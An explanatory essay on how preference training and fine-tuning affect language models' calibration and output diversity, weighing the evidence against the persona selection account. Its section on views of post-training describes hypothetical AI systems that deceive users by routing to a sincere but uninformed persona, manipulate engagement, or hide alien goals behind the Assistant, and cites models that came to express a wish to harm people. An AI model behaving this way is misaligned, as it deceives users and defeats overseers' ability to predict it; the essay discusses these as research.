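# Loss of calibration and output diversity after preference training, and whether character selection can explain it

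## What does it mean to say that post-training only selects a character?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, producing a base model. All later training is called post-training, and developers use it to make the model answer questions and follow instructions. The resulting assistants are much more useful than their base models, but their probabilities often match the facts less closely, and repeated answers to the same prompt are often more alike.

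According to one influential account, post-training makes a fairly modest change to a model. The base model can already continue text in the voices of many speakers, and post-training selects one of them, a helpful assistant, and fills in the details. People have defended versions of this account that differ considerably in strength, and whether the losses of calibration and output diversity fit it depends on the version.

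### How a base model assigns probabilities

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts by defining a language model as a conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, over the next token given the tokens before it. To produce text, software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the network again. "Predictor" is a convenient name for the network viewed only as a function from contexts to probabilities.

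Pretraining uses log loss, which penalises the network at each position by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain phrase one word follows 70% of the time and another 30%. A network that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits. One that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.10 bits, although it favours the same word. Training therefore pushes the network's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. In *Simulators* (2022), the writer janus pointed out that log loss favours a spread-out prediction where the context does not determine the next token. Because the frequencies come from human text, a base model learns to be what janus calls realistic, which includes reproducing human errors where humans would make them.

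Andreas uses a toy encyclopedia to explain how a function of this kind comes to simulate speakers. Its A-type authors believe one set of propositions, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions by a single author, without author labels. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

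The network as a whole has no coherent beliefs about the toy world, since its samples contradict one another. Andreas concludes that in a model trained on text by many authors whose beliefs conflict, beliefs exist only for the individual agents that it models in context. He grants that real models infer such agents much less cleanly, but he cites an example from real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they fixed the neuron's value by hand, it set the tone of the reviews that the network generated.

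A character is a simulated speaker or author of this sort, whose traits explain the text that the predictor produces. Many writers call it a "persona", while janus calls it a "simulacrum" and calls what generates it the "simulator". In *Simulators*, no simulacrum is the algorithm itself, just as no object in the world is a law of physics. The post came out in September 2022, just before ChatGPT, as the blog Astral Codex Ten notes, and is mainly about the pure predictor. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) applied the idea to dialogue systems and added that such a system keeps a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far. The system narrows this distribution as the conversation goes on, rather like a performer in improvised theatre, instead of committing to a single role in advance.

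### From base model to assistant

A base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if a developer writes a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", puts the request in the user's turn, and lets the model continue the text. The Assistant is the character whose turns the model writes, and the chat template is the set of markers that separates those turns from the user's. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the request.

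Prompting alone gives uneven results, so developers also change the network's weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts with example responses and train the network to predict those responses token by token. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text and far less of it.

Preference training raises the probability of responses that a judge has rated better than others. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, the model from which preference training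 started (usually the one that SFT produced). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, again with the reference model as the baseline.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a similar loop, but a program determines the reward. The model attempts a problem whose answer the program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests, and receives a reward if the check succeeds. RLVR is not preference training because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, although developers often use both on the same model.

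Marks and colleagues mostly describe post-training as one phase, which may be harmless for their purposes. But the difference between stages matters for calibration and variety, because SFT still trains the model to match a distribution of text, while the reinforcement methods train it to produce whatever scores well. A change in either property may therefore come from one stage and not another.

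### Confidence and variety in numbers

A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 0.8 to its answer on each of a hundred questions, about eighty of those answers are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups answers by similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

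If a model gives 40 answers with confidence 0.6 and 24 are right, its accuracy on them is 24/40 = 0.6, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. If it gives another 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and 48 are right, its accuracy on those is 48/60 = 0.8, so the gap is 0.1. The ECE weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that assigns 0.5 to every yes-or-no question and is right half the time has an ECE of zero.

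The confidence in such a calculation can be either the probability that the predictor assigns to the answer's tokens or a figure that the Assistant writes out ("I am 90% sure"). The two can disagree, so it matters a lot which one is used.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and a 70/30 split has 0.88 bits. The well-matched network above also has a loss of 0.88 bits, because entropy is the lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach on a distribution. Diversity collapse, which many researchers call mode collapse, is a large drop in the variety of outputs sampled for one prompt.

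Temperature is a sampling setting that changes how spread out the probabilities are. The network computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to one. Temperature, T, divides the logits before that step, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and renormalising. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 84/16 after renormalising, and the entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.62 bits. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 and renormalising is called sharpening. Training can have a similar effect by changing the weights, so that the distribution is narrower even at temperature 1.

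### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave the character account its current name and its most explicit form in February 2026. They claim no originality for the idea and list Andreas and janus among its sources. The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* has four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches the network a distribution over characters. Implicit in it are hypotheses about the Assistant: that it is helpful, say, or rude, or manipulative.
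2. Post-training updates this distribution, with the training episodes as evidence. When developers train on an input *x* with an output *y*, hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and hypotheses that predict the opposite lose it.
3. What results is still a distribution over possible Assistants, so chance and the content of the conversation go on affecting which one appears.
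4. The Assistant's behaviour is a key determiner of the whole system's behaviour. Anyone who wants to predict the system should ask what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues add disclaimers that are as important as the statement itself. They accept that post-training can teach new abilities. For example, no character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the network has to learn that the Assistant knows it. They do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent person across all contexts, that the network always stays in character or simulates the character well, or that the character explains everything.

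The best evidence for the model comes from odd generalisation. A network trained to insert security holes into code also began to generate text expressing a wish to harm people. Another, trained to use archaic names for birds, generated the claim that the United States has 38 states. Both results make sense if training is evidence about what sort of person is speaking, because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses those bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century. The model also fits the remedy, which is to have the user's prompt explicitly ask for insecure code. The same training examples then no longer produce a broadly malicious Assistant, since writing bad code on request is little evidence of someone's character.

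Later work suggests the same. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters. The stories contained no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, but their patterns still carried over to it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions extracted early in pretraining still steered the model after all of post-training. Post-training mainly strengthened or weakened these directions, and the weakening happened largely at the DPO stage.

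This evidence all concerns traits (malice, historical period, sarcasm, sycophancy). It gives good reason to think that the machinery for representing characters survives post-training and that training works through it, but almost no information about whether answers given a probability of 0.7 are still correct as often as they were in the base model. Marks and colleagues also caution about the interpretability results that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned afterwards, in which case researchers would mostly find the former.

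### How much the character is supposed to explain

The strongest version of the claim is that fine-tuning is only conditioning. Conditioning a probability distribution means revising it in light of evidence, and a prompt does this to a base model without changing its weights. On this view, training on examples does the same thing more durably. The base model has implicit hypotheses about who wrote a given text. Training changes the probabilities of these hypotheses roughly as Bayes' rule would, and the fine-tuned model predicts according to the new probabilities. Any change in its output probabilities must then come from a change in the probability of a hypothesis the base model already had. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

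The strict form of what they call the operating system view is slightly weaker than the conditioning view. On this view, the post-trained network is still purely a predictive model, a neutral engine that runs a simulation containing the Assistant. Post-training may have changed the rules by which the engine runs the simulation, or given the Assistant different traits, but the engine still only simulates. The conditioning view implies this one, but the reverse does not hold, because an engine with changed rules need not be a reweighted version of the old one.

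The relaxed form of the operating system view allows for "lightweight" changes that are not part of any simulation. One example is a network trained never to produce sexual content. It might work like a simulator whose output passes through a content filter, which would block such content even if no simulated character were prudish. The relaxed view still denies that such changes amount to new goals or agency.

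On the router view, post-training builds a mechanism that chooses between characters, and its choices can serve a goal that none of the characters has. Suppose developers train a system to keep users engaged. It could keep several versions of the Assistant, estimate how bored the user is, and switch versions when the estimate gets too high. Marks and colleagues also describe a hypothetical network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob answers sincerely, so the user is deceived even though neither character lies.

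The shoggoth view, at the far end, is that the network has goals of its own, possibly alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. It is named after a tentacled monster that wears a friendly mask in internet cartoons.

Marks and colleagues are unsure where on this range the truth lies. They give two reasons to expect the character to explain a lot. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, and a network can easily fit a helpful person's conversations by reusing its existing ability to simulate people. But the evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes and another in which small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. They also report evidence against the purely predictive versions, including a test in which a post-trained model's predictions for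 a coin toss leaned towards the result that the Assistant would prefer. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, also expresses doubt about whether the explanation is complete, and adds that heavier post-training may make future systems less like characters.

This question matters mainly for predicting how the system will behave. If the character explains everything, someone who understood the Assistant's beliefs, goals and habits would never be surprised by the system, and making the system safe would only require giving the Assistant safe intentions. If there is also a filter, that person would occasionally be surprised, and with a router or a shoggoth the surprises could be serious.

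The range runs from no agency outside the characters to a great deal of it, so it is hard to apply to the present question, because a badly calibrated distribution is not an agent. Poor calibration could be a serious problem for the conditioning view but compatible with the relaxed operating system view, at least if a general change in how the network spreads its probabilities counts as lightweight. Marks and colleagues do not say how large a change can be before it stops counting as lightweight.

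### Whose probabilities are they?

Defenders of character selection insist on distinguishing the character, which can be confident or hesitant, from the predictor, which assigns token probabilities. The challenge to their view starts from this distinction.

Suppose a hundred pundits each write an article forecasting the same election. All of them are certain, but seventy name the incumbent and thirty name the challenger. Given only the opening words of one of these articles, a good predictor assigns 0.7 to the incumbent's name and 0.3 to the challenger's, even though no pundit thinks the incumbent has a 70% chance. If further training moves the split to 84/16, no pundit has become more confident, since they were all certain already. Conversely, the Assistant may write that it is unsure of an answer while the predictor assigns 0.99 to the next token, and making the Assistant sound humbler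 need not change that probability.

A defender of selection could reply that training may have shifted weight towards a group of pundits in which 84% name the incumbent. This is fair, because part of the spread in a prediction comes from uncertainty about who is speaking, and selecting a speaker should remove that part. *R$^2$A* (2026) calls this step persona selection, which settles what character applies in a context, and separates it from persona realization, which turns that character into text. It does not suppose that the network keeps the two in separate modules. Marks and colleagues could also reply that a network of limited ability may simulate the right character badly.

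So a fall in entropy or a rise in ECE does not refute character selection by itself. A change in the predictor's probabilities would count against it if the character stayed the same. For example, if preference training makes the predictor assign a probability of 0.84 to a word that the same character, in the same situation, would say 70% of the time, then the training has done something other than select a character.

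## Are token probabilities less well calibrated after post-training?

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 academic and professional subjects, and recorded the probability that GPT-4 assigned to A, B, C and D for each question. It sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted how often the letters in each bin were correct. The pretrained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse for the post-trained model on the same questions.

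The graphs don't show which part of post-training was responsible. OpenAI attributes the change to post-training as a whole and, apart from the use of RLHF, discloses almost nothing about how it trained the model. A loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the base and RLHF models did equally well on average in the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine newer flagship models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

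OpenAI plotted all four letters for each question in the GPT-4 graphs, whereas many researchers score only the letter with the highest probability. This affects comparisons with later work because the two methods can give different ECEs for the same model. Suppose a model always assigns 0.94 to its top letter and 0.02 to each of the others, and the top letter is right 70% of the time. The gap between probability and accuracy for the top letter is 0.24, which is the ECE if only that letter is scored. If the other three letters are each right 10% of the time, their gaps are 0.08 each, and the ECE over all four letters is 0.12.

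### Three kinds of confidence

The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, which is one token, so its probability can serve directly as the model's confidence in that answer. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of each string depends on the wording as well as on the model's confidence that the answer is Paris. Researchers can instead sample many answers, group those that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 samples mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.7.

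The Assistant can also state its confidence in words, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that an instruction-tuned model's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities. An assistant whose token probabilities are overconfident may therefore not be overconfident in what it writes. The experiments below all concern token probabilities, which researchers read directly or estimate from repeated samples.

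### Why a base model is calibrated at all

A base model might not be calibrated about facts, because it learns the frequencies of human text, which is often false. If nine in ten writers complete a sentence with a popular misconception, the best possible predictor of the text gives the misconception a probability of 0.9.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model can separate true answers from false ones that are statistically appealing, such as the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better at this than GPT-3.5, and that most of the improvement came after RLHF. So the same post-training that made GPT-4's probabilities for exam answers less well calibrated also made it better at rejecting common falsehoods.

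Exams are different because most text that looks like an answered exam contains correct answers. Researchers usually strengthen this effect by putting several correctly answered questions, often five, before the test question. The next answer in such a document is very likely to be correct too, so predicting the text is nearly the same as predicting the correct answer. In character selection terms, the prompt has already selected a well-informed author. The remaining uncertainty mostly reflects the network's limited knowledge of what that author would write, and log loss penalises a network for understating that uncertainty.

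This argument covers only single tokens. It doesn't explain why the probabilities should still be calibrated after someone samples whole sentences and groups them by meaning, since the pretraining objective isn't defined over meanings.

### When calibration extends to meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most probable meaning a probability of 0.7, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. On all such questions, the model could multiply the probability of every string with that meaning by about 0.64 and renormalise. The 0.7 would become 0.45 and the other 0.3 would stay the same, so renormalising would give 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. This would lower the model's log loss by about 0.03 bits per question on average. They argue that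 a well-trained base model should already have learned such a simple correction.

In general, let $c$ be the model's confidence in its favourite meaning. The correction changes the probability of each answer string $z$ to

$$p'(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ has the favourite meaning} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in its favourite meanings if and only if no choice of $\tau$ lowers its average log loss. To see why, take all the questions with confidence $c$ and let $a$ be the fraction on which the favourite meaning is right. The correction changes the average loss by

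$$-a\tau + \log(c\,e^{\tau} + 1 - c).$$

The slope of this expression at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a small negative $\tau$ reduces the loss, and if accuracy exceeds confidence, a small positive $\tau$ does. If the two are equal, no small change in $\tau$ reduces the loss.

The theorem doesn't establish whether real training finds these corrections, so the explanation needs two more steps, and the researchers have proved only weaker versions of them. First, they assume that pretraining makes every improvement the network could easily learn. Second, they argue that a correction of this kind is easy to learn if the network can estimate, before it writes the first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. It needs this estimate early because it writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to start by adjusting the probabilities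 of the words that might begin such an answer.

The second step can be tested without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues took Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained a small add-on for each to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the models whose answers the add-on could predict well were also better calibrated.

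Their main experiment comprises over 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They put five worked examples before each question and drew 50 answers to it at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models, even those with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated over meanings when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

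Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when prompted to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought), but this time they were underconfident. The most common answer across 50 attempts was almost always right, but it made up a smaller share of the attempts than its accuracy warranted. The theory accounts for this, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its final answer from the question alone. Poor calibration therefore isn't always caused by post-training, and comparing a base model that answers briefly with an assistant that reasons first mixes up the effects of post-training and reasoning.

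### Which stage does the damage?

On this theory, SFT should do little harm to calibration, because it keeps the log loss used in pretraining. RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimise other objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect models to be calibrated after such training, though it doesn't rule it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of the base model Mistral-7B, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated. The comparison is fairly clean because all three models share the same pretraining and the SFT and DPO models differ only in the preference training, but it covers only one model lineage.

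In an earlier study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions and responses from two sources. Alpaca has 52,000 examples that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, and the OpenAssistant set has 11,000 exchanges written by volunteers. They cut the sets to the same size when comparing them. They measured token-level ECE on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

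SFT generally made calibration worse on all three tasks, and Alpaca worsened it more than the volunteers' OpenAssistant data did. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's lack of variety is the reason, since its responses cluster tightly by meaning while OpenAssistant's are more spread out. When they then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model, its ECE did not rise significantly, even after three passes through the data.

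This result doesn't show that RLHF is harmless. The researchers used LoRA for the RLHF stage to save computing power, and their SFT experiments had shown that LoRA largely prevents the loss of calibration. With LoRA, extra epochs of SFT often changed the ECE by only about 0.001, while training all the weights made it visibly worse. So their RLHF may have done little harm because LoRA kept the changes to the model small. The model was also already miscalibrated when RLHF began, so it had less calibration to lose. The preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people, and GPT-4 was ranking its own responses alongside those of two other models.

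Their evidence against SFT is stronger, but it contradicts the theory less than it seems to. Log loss favours true frequencies only in the text it is computed on, and instruction data is a small and unusual sample. A network trained three times on the same few thousand responses can also reduce its training loss by becoming more certain of them, even if its loss on new responses rises. The results over time look like this kind of overfitting. After one epoch on the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but its calibration then worsened rapidly. The harm from SFT therefore seems to depend on the data and the length of training. Preference training has a more basic problem, because its objective would not reward accurate probabilities even with unlimited fresh data.

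The SFT results also bear on character selection. Zhu and colleagues found that ECE rose while accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the probabilities changed without a matching gain in knowledge. If fine-tuning had only selected a better-informed author, confidence and accuracy should have risen together.

Later work on preference-trained models gives larger numbers but doesn't settle the dispute. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested four open models on 2,000 questions from MMLU and two other multiple-choice sets, and again on science questions from ARC-Challenge. They told each model to answer with a single letter and rescaled the probabilities of the available letters to sum to one. These were the results before they tried to restore calibration:

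| Model | Accuracy | ECE, top letter | ECE, averaged over letters | ECE on ARC-Challenge, top letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 62% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43% | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 62% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B, after DPO | 63% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

An ECE of 0.20 is large. If the Tulu model is overconfident at every confidence level, it is about 82% confident on average but right only 62% of the time. However, Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, and passed over Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B partly because its calibration was decent. The table therefore shows that calibration can get this bad in a preference-trained model, but it is weak evidence of how bad calibration usually is.

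Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but they describe only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations. If that description is complete, Vicuna had no preference training, and its ECE of 0.14 is evidence for Zhu and colleagues' view. The other three models went through SFT and then DPO, so the figures in the table don't separate the effects of the two stages.

The likely causes of the disagreement are the training data, the number of epochs, the use of LoRA and the choice between RLHF and DPO, which all vary at once. Model size doesn't explain it, because Zhu and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, as did Nakkiran and colleagues in their three-way comparison. On current evidence, either stage can harm calibration. The idea that preference training adds harm of its own is reasonable in theory, but among these studies the direct evidence for it comes mainly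 from one model lineage, Mistral.

### A loss of ranking as well

A model might inflate all its confidences but still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, or its confidence might become a poorer guide to which answers are right. ECE can't distinguish these two problems, but a measure called AUROC detects the second. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences matters, so inflating them all in the same way leaves AUROC unchanged.

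*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2-Chat, the assistant Meta built from it. For each of 1,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, the researchers drew 12 answers at temperature 0.6 and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. They then used AUROC to score how well this uncertainty ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, which they call calibration, although it measures only ranking. The base model scored 87.5% and the chat model 79.2%. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, the scores were 77.8% and 68.1%.

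When Cox and colleagues spread the same 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, the chat model improved to 83.6% and 73.1% while the base model hardly changed, which closed about half of the gap on both sets. The chat model's answers seem to depend more on the exact wording of the question, so repeated samples for one wording understate the model's uncertainty.

The sampling method makes it hard to tell whether post-training scrambles the order of a model's confidences or only inflates them. If a model's distribution has become narrow, all 12 of its answers may agree on many questions, whether they are right or wrong. Those questions then tie for lowest uncertainty, and ties pull AUROC towards 50% even if the underlying probabilities are still in a useful order. Direct access to the probabilities would help resolve this. Meta applied both SFT and RLHF to Llama 2-Chat, so the comparison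 also doesn't show which stage caused the loss.

### Reasoning models and closed models

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLVR, although developers now use it heavily to train models that reason at length before they answer. Nakkiran and colleagues list RLVR among the methods that carry no theoretical guarantee of calibration, but their step-by-step comparison stops at DPO. Results about preference training can't fill this gap, because rewarding correct answers could change calibration by a different amount or even in the opposite direction.

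Reasoning also makes calibration harder to measure. Once a model has written out its working and concluded that the answer is C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, so its probability is little evidence of whether the working was sound. Researchers need to sample the whole chain of reasoning many times and count how often each final answer appears. A fair test of RLVR would compare the trained model with its own base model while both reason step by step, because chain-of-thought disturbs calibration by itself. The direction of the error may also depend on the problems. In experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school mathematics and overconfident on a harder, mostly competition-level set.

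Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend examining calibration along the entire chain of reasoning, because an overconfident mistake early on can lead to a wrong final answer.

Outsiders often can't see a closed model's token probabilities. They can partly get around this by sampling repeatedly, as Cox and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, but sampling measures only the finished assistant. Measuring what post-training changed also requires the base model, which companies seldom offer alongside a closed assistant. The before-and-after evidence therefore comes mostly from open models, many with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and from the two graphs that OpenAI published in 2023. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence whether the largest current models have the same problem, or how large it is.

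## How much output diversity is lost, and at which training stage?

In 2022, users of OpenAI's models noticed that the instruction-following versions gave nearly the same answer each time they were asked the same question, and many blamed RLHF. Later experiments confirmed the loss of variety but showed that supervised fine-tuning can cause most of it.

### An early claim about RLHF, and its correction

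In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus compared text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, with davinci, an older base model. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered that there is no one answer to this question, even at temperature 1. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. The base model's answers varied much more between samples.

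The two models also differed when janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. People have favourite numbers, so the model might have been imitating a person who chooses badly. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still had a strong favourite, usually the highest number. But the narrowing depended on the context. When the prompt looked like a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002's distribution was fairly flat, even flatter than the base model's.

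Raising the temperature didn't restore much diversity. At 1.4 the answers to the question about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon became nonsense. Editing an answer partway through often made little difference, because the continuation returned to the same closing sentence.

The post originally had RLHF in its title, but janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on outputs from earlier models that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The observations still stand, but they are evidence that a model can collapse without RLHF. Human preferences could still have contributed, because the raters' preferences determined which outputs the model learned to imitate. Text-davinci-002 also descends from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so some of its differences from davinci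 may have nothing to do with post-training.

A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, covers text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not show the strong bias toward 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's outputs were not consistently more spread out than those of the two post-trained models. The reply suggests that the penalty in RLHF may keep a model's entropy close to that of its reference model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

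The reply covers only four prompts and is suitably cautious. It acknowledges that OpenAI's calibration graphs for GPT-4, published after the tests, are an example of RLHF lowering entropy. One commenter had also found text-davinci-003 much more monotonous than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, despite the random-number results. The commenter thought that next-token entropy might be the wrong measure. A model whose stories all end in a wedding party may still have many ways to word them, which would keep its next-token entropy high.

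### Why measures of variety disagree

Suppose one model always answers a yes-or-no question with "no" but has eight equally likely ways of phrasing it, so its responses have an entropy of 3 bits. A second model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" and always phrases each answer the same way, so its responses have an entropy of 1 bit. The first model has higher entropy because its wording varies more, even though the second model varies more in what it answers.

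Researchers therefore use several measures. A lexical measure counts the distinct sequences of words in a set of outputs and corrects for length. A semantic measure uses a separate network to turn each output into a vector, then averages the distance between pairs of vectors. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A logical measure uses a classifier to check whether the outputs imply or contradict one another.

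For problems with a checkable answer, researchers also compare pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If all the attempts are alike, extra attempts don't help, so pass@k is close to pass@1.

Entropy and pass@k can move in opposite directions even within a single SFT run. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three checkpoints with increasing amounts of SFT on a set of mathematics problems. Between the first and second checkpoints, token entropy fell from 0.281 to 0.184, but the gap between pass@k and pass@1 grew from 13.7 to 15.3 points, meaning that repeated attempts became more useful. By the third, after heavy training had brought the training loss almost to zero, entropy had fallen to 0.024 and the gap had shrunk to 11.2 points.

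In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) distinguished the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs. They found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the two.

### RLHF compared with SFT

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares SFT and RLHF more carefully. It uses models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For both tasks, RLHF started from the SFT model, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

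They measured two kinds of diversity. For diversity within an input, they sampled 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 prompts and measured how much the 16 differed. For diversity across inputs, they took one output from each of the 500 prompts and measured how much those differed. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by giving the same answer every time to a particular question but writing very differently about each new question.

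RLHF models gave much less varied responses to the same prompt than SFT models did. Their responses to different prompts were also less varied, though the drop was smaller and appeared only on some measures, so they tended to write somewhat similar text whatever the prompt. But they did better than the SFT models on unfamiliar kinds of input.

This is good evidence that RLHF can reduce variety despite the penalty. But Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so their comparison doesn't show how much variety was lost before RLHF.

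### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, answered that question for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They studied 13 models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model:

- The three Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR followed.
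- The three Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same kinds of training, but with SFT data from a wider range of sources.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, story-writing and questions about contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. These are the average shares of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage:

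| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| RLVR | 38% | 34% |

SFT accounts for the whole net loss in the Think models. It removed 62% of the base model's diversity, DPO removed another 4%, and RLVR restored about 4%. In the Instruct models, SFT left diversity 38% below the base model's. DPO then removed another 23% of the base model's diversity, which was more than a third of what remained after SFT.

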